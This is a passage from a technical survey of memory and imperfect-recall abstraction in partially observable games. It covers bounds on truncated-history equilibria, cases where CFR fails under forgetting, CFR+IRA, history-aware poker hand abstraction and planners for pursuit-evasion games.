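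A player who remembers the last $k+1$ observations always earns 1. With any shorter window, the player has forgotten the coin and earns 1/2 on average, so extending the window from one observation to $k$ doesn't help.

For $k=10$, a player with perfect recall has 2 × 4^10 = 2,097,152 information states at the end. A player with a window of ten observations still needs 1,048,576 entries and earns only 1/2, while a player who remembers only the coin needs two entries and earns 1. Most of the history is useless here, but a program must identify which part to keep.

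Even a short window would be enough if it included the player's own moves and the player could move freely while waiting. The player could choose "left" after heads and "right" after tails, then repeat that move until the end. But an opponent who saw these moves could also learn the secret.

### When old information fades

Windows work when old information gradually loses its influence. Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, prove this for endless games with discounted payoffs, any number of players and payoffs that need not sum to zero. They construct a finite game in which players know only the last $\ell$ pieces of public information and the last $\ell$ pieces of their own private information. Any equilibrium of the finite game is an ε-equilibrium of the original, so even a player who remembers everything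 can gain at most

$$\varepsilon(\ell)=\frac{2r}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[4f(\ell)+4\gamma\,g(\ell)+\max_i f_i(\ell)\Big]$$

by deviating. Here $r$ is the largest payoff per step in absolute value and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The remaining terms measure how much the forgotten information matters:

- $f(\ell)$ is the largest change in the public belief when an arbitrary guess replaces everything before the window. The public belief covers the hidden state and the players' recent private information.
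- $g(\ell)$ is the most that private information from before the window can change the probabilities of the next public information.
- $f_i(\ell)$ is the largest change in player $i$'s own belief when player $i$ forgets everything before the window.

The theorem requires all of these to shrink to zero as the window grows. It also requires that the rules by which new information arrives stay the same over time, and that beliefs based on public information not depend on the players' strategies.

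Sang and Maheshwari give an example in which forgetting is exponentially fast. A hidden state changes at random, everyone sees a noisy signal of it, and the other players' private states are redrawn at every step. If the current hidden state has little influence on the next one and the signals are noisy enough, $f$ and $f_i$ are at most $\alpha^\ell$ for some $\alpha<1$, and $g$ is zero.

With $\alpha=0.5$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $r=1$, the error is at most $1000\times0.5^\ell$. A window of 14 steps reduces this bound to about 0.06, in a game where a player's total payoff is at most 10. But the finite game may still be huge. With four possible pieces of public information per step, there are about 268 million public windows. For each one, a player needs a rule that assigns an action to every private window. With two possible private observations per step and two actions, there are $2^{16384}$ such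 rules.

In the coin example, until the window is long enough to include the coin, the player's belief stays far from that of a player who remembers it. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for shorter windows.

The condition that beliefs must not depend on strategies rules out poker. In Kuhn poker, if player 1 bets every king, a third of jacks and no queens, an observer who sees a bet should assign probability 3/4 to the king. If player 1 bets every hand, that probability is 1/3. The condition also fails in the ring game, because the players remember their own secret moves, and the probabilities of those moves depend on their strategies. The theorem therefore excludes many games with hidden moves, where a short memory would save the most. In Sang and Maheshwari's example, the only player whose actions are public has no private information to reveal.

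Research on single-player problems has also justified short windows through *observability*, which requires observations to remain informative about the hidden state.

### What can go wrong when players forget

A program can also merge information states directly, so that the player has to act the same way in all of them. If this makes the player forget something they once knew, the result is an *imperfect-recall abstraction*. Abstractions with perfect recall shrink the game less, because players still remember all their own moves and the number of information states therefore grows exponentially with the number of moves (Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský, *Constructing Imperfect Recall Abstractions to Solve Large Extensive-Form Games*, 2018).

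Forgetting can leave a game without an equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Suppose player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails, forgets the choice and then chooses again. Player 2 chooses heads or tails once, without seeing either of player 1's choices. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if all three choices agree, and otherwise both players score zero.

With perfect recall, player 1 could pick a side at random and choose it twice, which guarantees 1/2 on average. If player 1 forgets the first choice, player 1 can only choose heads with some probability $p$ the first time and an independent probability $q$ the second time. Player 2 can then limit player 1 to the smaller of $pq$ and $(1-p)(1-q)$, which is never more than 1/4. But against any fixed strategy of player 2, player 1 can earn at least 1/2 by choosing player 2's more likely side twice. In an equilibrium, neither player could gain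 by changing strategy, so player 1 would have to earn both at least 1/2 and at most 1/4. This is impossible, so the game has no equilibrium.

A player can still look for a *maxmin strategy*, which has the best possible worst-case payoff. Bošanský, Čermák and colleagues (2016), in *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall*, note that such a strategy is NP-hard to find and may require irrational probabilities. Their algorithm approximates one to any desired precision. It may need exponentially many steps, but it typically solved random games with up to 5,000 states within a few minutes.

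CFR is much faster but can fail badly. Suppose player 1 also loses ten points whenever player 1's own two choices differ. CFR starts with every choice at 50%. Heads and tails then have the same expected payoff at each information state, so every regret is zero and CFR never changes the strategy. Player 1 earns 1/4 − 5 = −4.75 on average, although choosing heads both times would guarantee at least 0. To improve, player 1 would have to change both choices together, but CFR updates each information state separately. With perfect recall, the local regrets would limit the total regret, but here they are all zero while the total regret is 5.25 per game.

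Bošanský and colleagues give another example in which a strategy with no local regret can be arbitrarily far below the maxmin value. Both games have A-loss recall, since player 1 forgets only their own actions. A-loss recall alone is therefore not enough to make CFR reliable. The same caution applies to LAMIR's learned abstractions.

### When forgetting is harmless

CFR keeps its guarantee if the forgotten information makes no difference to the rest of the game. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with a poker game that uses dice. Each player privately rolls a die before each of two betting rounds, and the higher total wins. In the second round, a player can forget the separate rolls and remember only their sum, because a 1 followed by a 5 is worth as much as a 4 followed by a 2. This reduces 36 pairs of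 rolls to 11 totals for each sequence of bets.

A game is *well-formed* if, whenever two information states are merged, every possible ending from one has a counterpart from the other with the same later actions by the player who forgets. The two endings must have equal or proportional payoffs and chance probabilities, and the opponents must be unable to tell them apart. CFR's regret in the original game then shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ with the number of iterations $T$. If the payoffs and probabilities are equal, the bound depends on the number of merged information states instead of the original number.

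Under this rule, a player in the coin example can forget the suits but not how the coin landed, because the same answer wins after heads and loses after tails. Lanctot and colleagues also prove a regret bound for cases where the payoffs match only approximately. In tests on dice poker, Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Bluff (a version of Liar's Dice), accepting slightly more regret saved a lot of memory.

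These conditions are too strict to make many games small enough. CFR+IRA, an algorithm by Čermák and colleagues, instead adjusts what players remember as it runs. It can start with a very coarse abstraction that merges a player's information states if the player has made the same number of moves and has the same number of actions available. It then runs CFR+ and compares its progress with the guarantee for the original game. If progress is too slow, it splits some of the merged information states.

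CFR+IRA provably converges to an equilibrium of the original two-player zero-sum game. In one test it needed only 0.9% of the original information states to reach the desired accuracy. Merging information states can greatly reduce memory use, but it doesn't remove any histories from the game tree, so it does not by itself let a program search further ahead in the same time.

### Poker hands with and without a past

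Poker programs have long used a more extreme form of imperfect recall. They group hands by their current and future strength and ignore how the hands developed. *KrwEmd* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this leaves out. In the last betting round of Texas hold'em, a player's cards can be in about 2.4 billion different situations, after removing equivalent ones. Methods that use only the current chances of winning, tying and losing can distinguish at most 20,687 of them. Adding the chances from the three earlier rounds raises that maximum to 577 million.

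The past matters partly because an opponent's bets on the earlier cards make some hands more likely than others, while these chances are calculated for a random hand.

More groups usually give a better strategy, so a fair test has to keep the number equal. KrwEmd can match the number by clustering hands according to their chances of winning in the current and earlier rounds, with an adjustable weight for each round. Fu and colleagues tested it on Numeral211 hold'em, which has a 40-card deck and three betting rounds and is small enough to measure exploitability. They gave KrwEmd 3,957 groups in the last round, the most that a method without history could distinguish. Its strategy was less exploitable than the one without history, even with the worst weights they tried.

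KrwEmd also did better than two standard methods when all three were limited to 396 groups in the last round. Recent rounds mattered more than early ones, as the best weights in that test were 16 for the current round, 4 for the one before it and 1 for the first. In this game, then, a program benefits from remembering some of the past but can store the older parts less precisely. Fu and colleagues expect the same in full hold'em, where they could not measure exploitability.

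### Two planners for continuous space

Robots and drones move through continuous space, so even the number of possible positions is infinite. At each step, the planner in *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (Krusniak, Xu and colleagues, 2025) looks only a few steps ahead and computes strategies that map each player's last few observations to an action.

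To avoid modelling beliefs about beliefs, the planner keeps a set of sampled situations, each with the positions and recent observations of all the players. It mostly updates these samples without its own real observations. Otherwise, its simulated opponents would respond to information that real opponents don't have, as happens in Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search. The planner then improves every player's strategy by gradient steps until the costs stop changing.

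This procedure may not converge, and it finds only strategies that never randomize. Some pursuit games have no equilibrium in such strategies. Two players can also settle on different equilibria. In one case, the pursuer expected the evader to turn right at the boundary, but the evader planned to turn left. Solving the game several times and dividing the samples among the solutions reduced this problem, but there is no bound on how exploitable the play is.

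Krusniak and colleagues tested the planner on a game of tag between drones with limited fields of view, using windows of six steps. Against an evader that ignored future observations, planning for them reduced the pursuer's average distance cost from 12.6 to 10.0. In a version with obstacles, the evader did slightly worse when it planned for future observations. The distance fell from 19.6 to 18.9, though this difference is smaller than the standard errors of about 1.3. They suspect that good hiding requires a longer memory. The planner is not yet fast enough for real-time use. In one test, increasing the lookahead from one step to seven raised the solving time from 4.4 to 19.5 seconds, and in theory solving time grows exponentially with the lookahead.

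Becker and Sunberg keep full histories and sample only the world states. In two-player zero-sum games, they solve the resulting tree with external-sampling CFR and prove that, with enough samples and iterations, the result is probably close to an equilibrium of the real game.

The bound depends heavily on depth. The part of the error that comes from CFR is proportional to

$$\frac{(|A|^3C)^{(D+1)/2}}{\sqrt T},$$

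where $|A|$ is the number of actions per player, $C$ is the number of samples per node, $D$ is the depth and $T$ is the number of iterations. Becker and Sunberg tested a game of tag with six directions of movement, 100 samples per node and a depth of five. For these numbers, each additional step of lookahead multiplies the iterations needed for the same guarantee by 21,600. Bringing the expression down to 1 would take about 10^26 iterations, while the test used 1,000. They call their bounds extremely loose, and the program did learn to move unpredictably, as a good player must in this game. It plans only once, from the start of the game, and does not yet re-solve during play.
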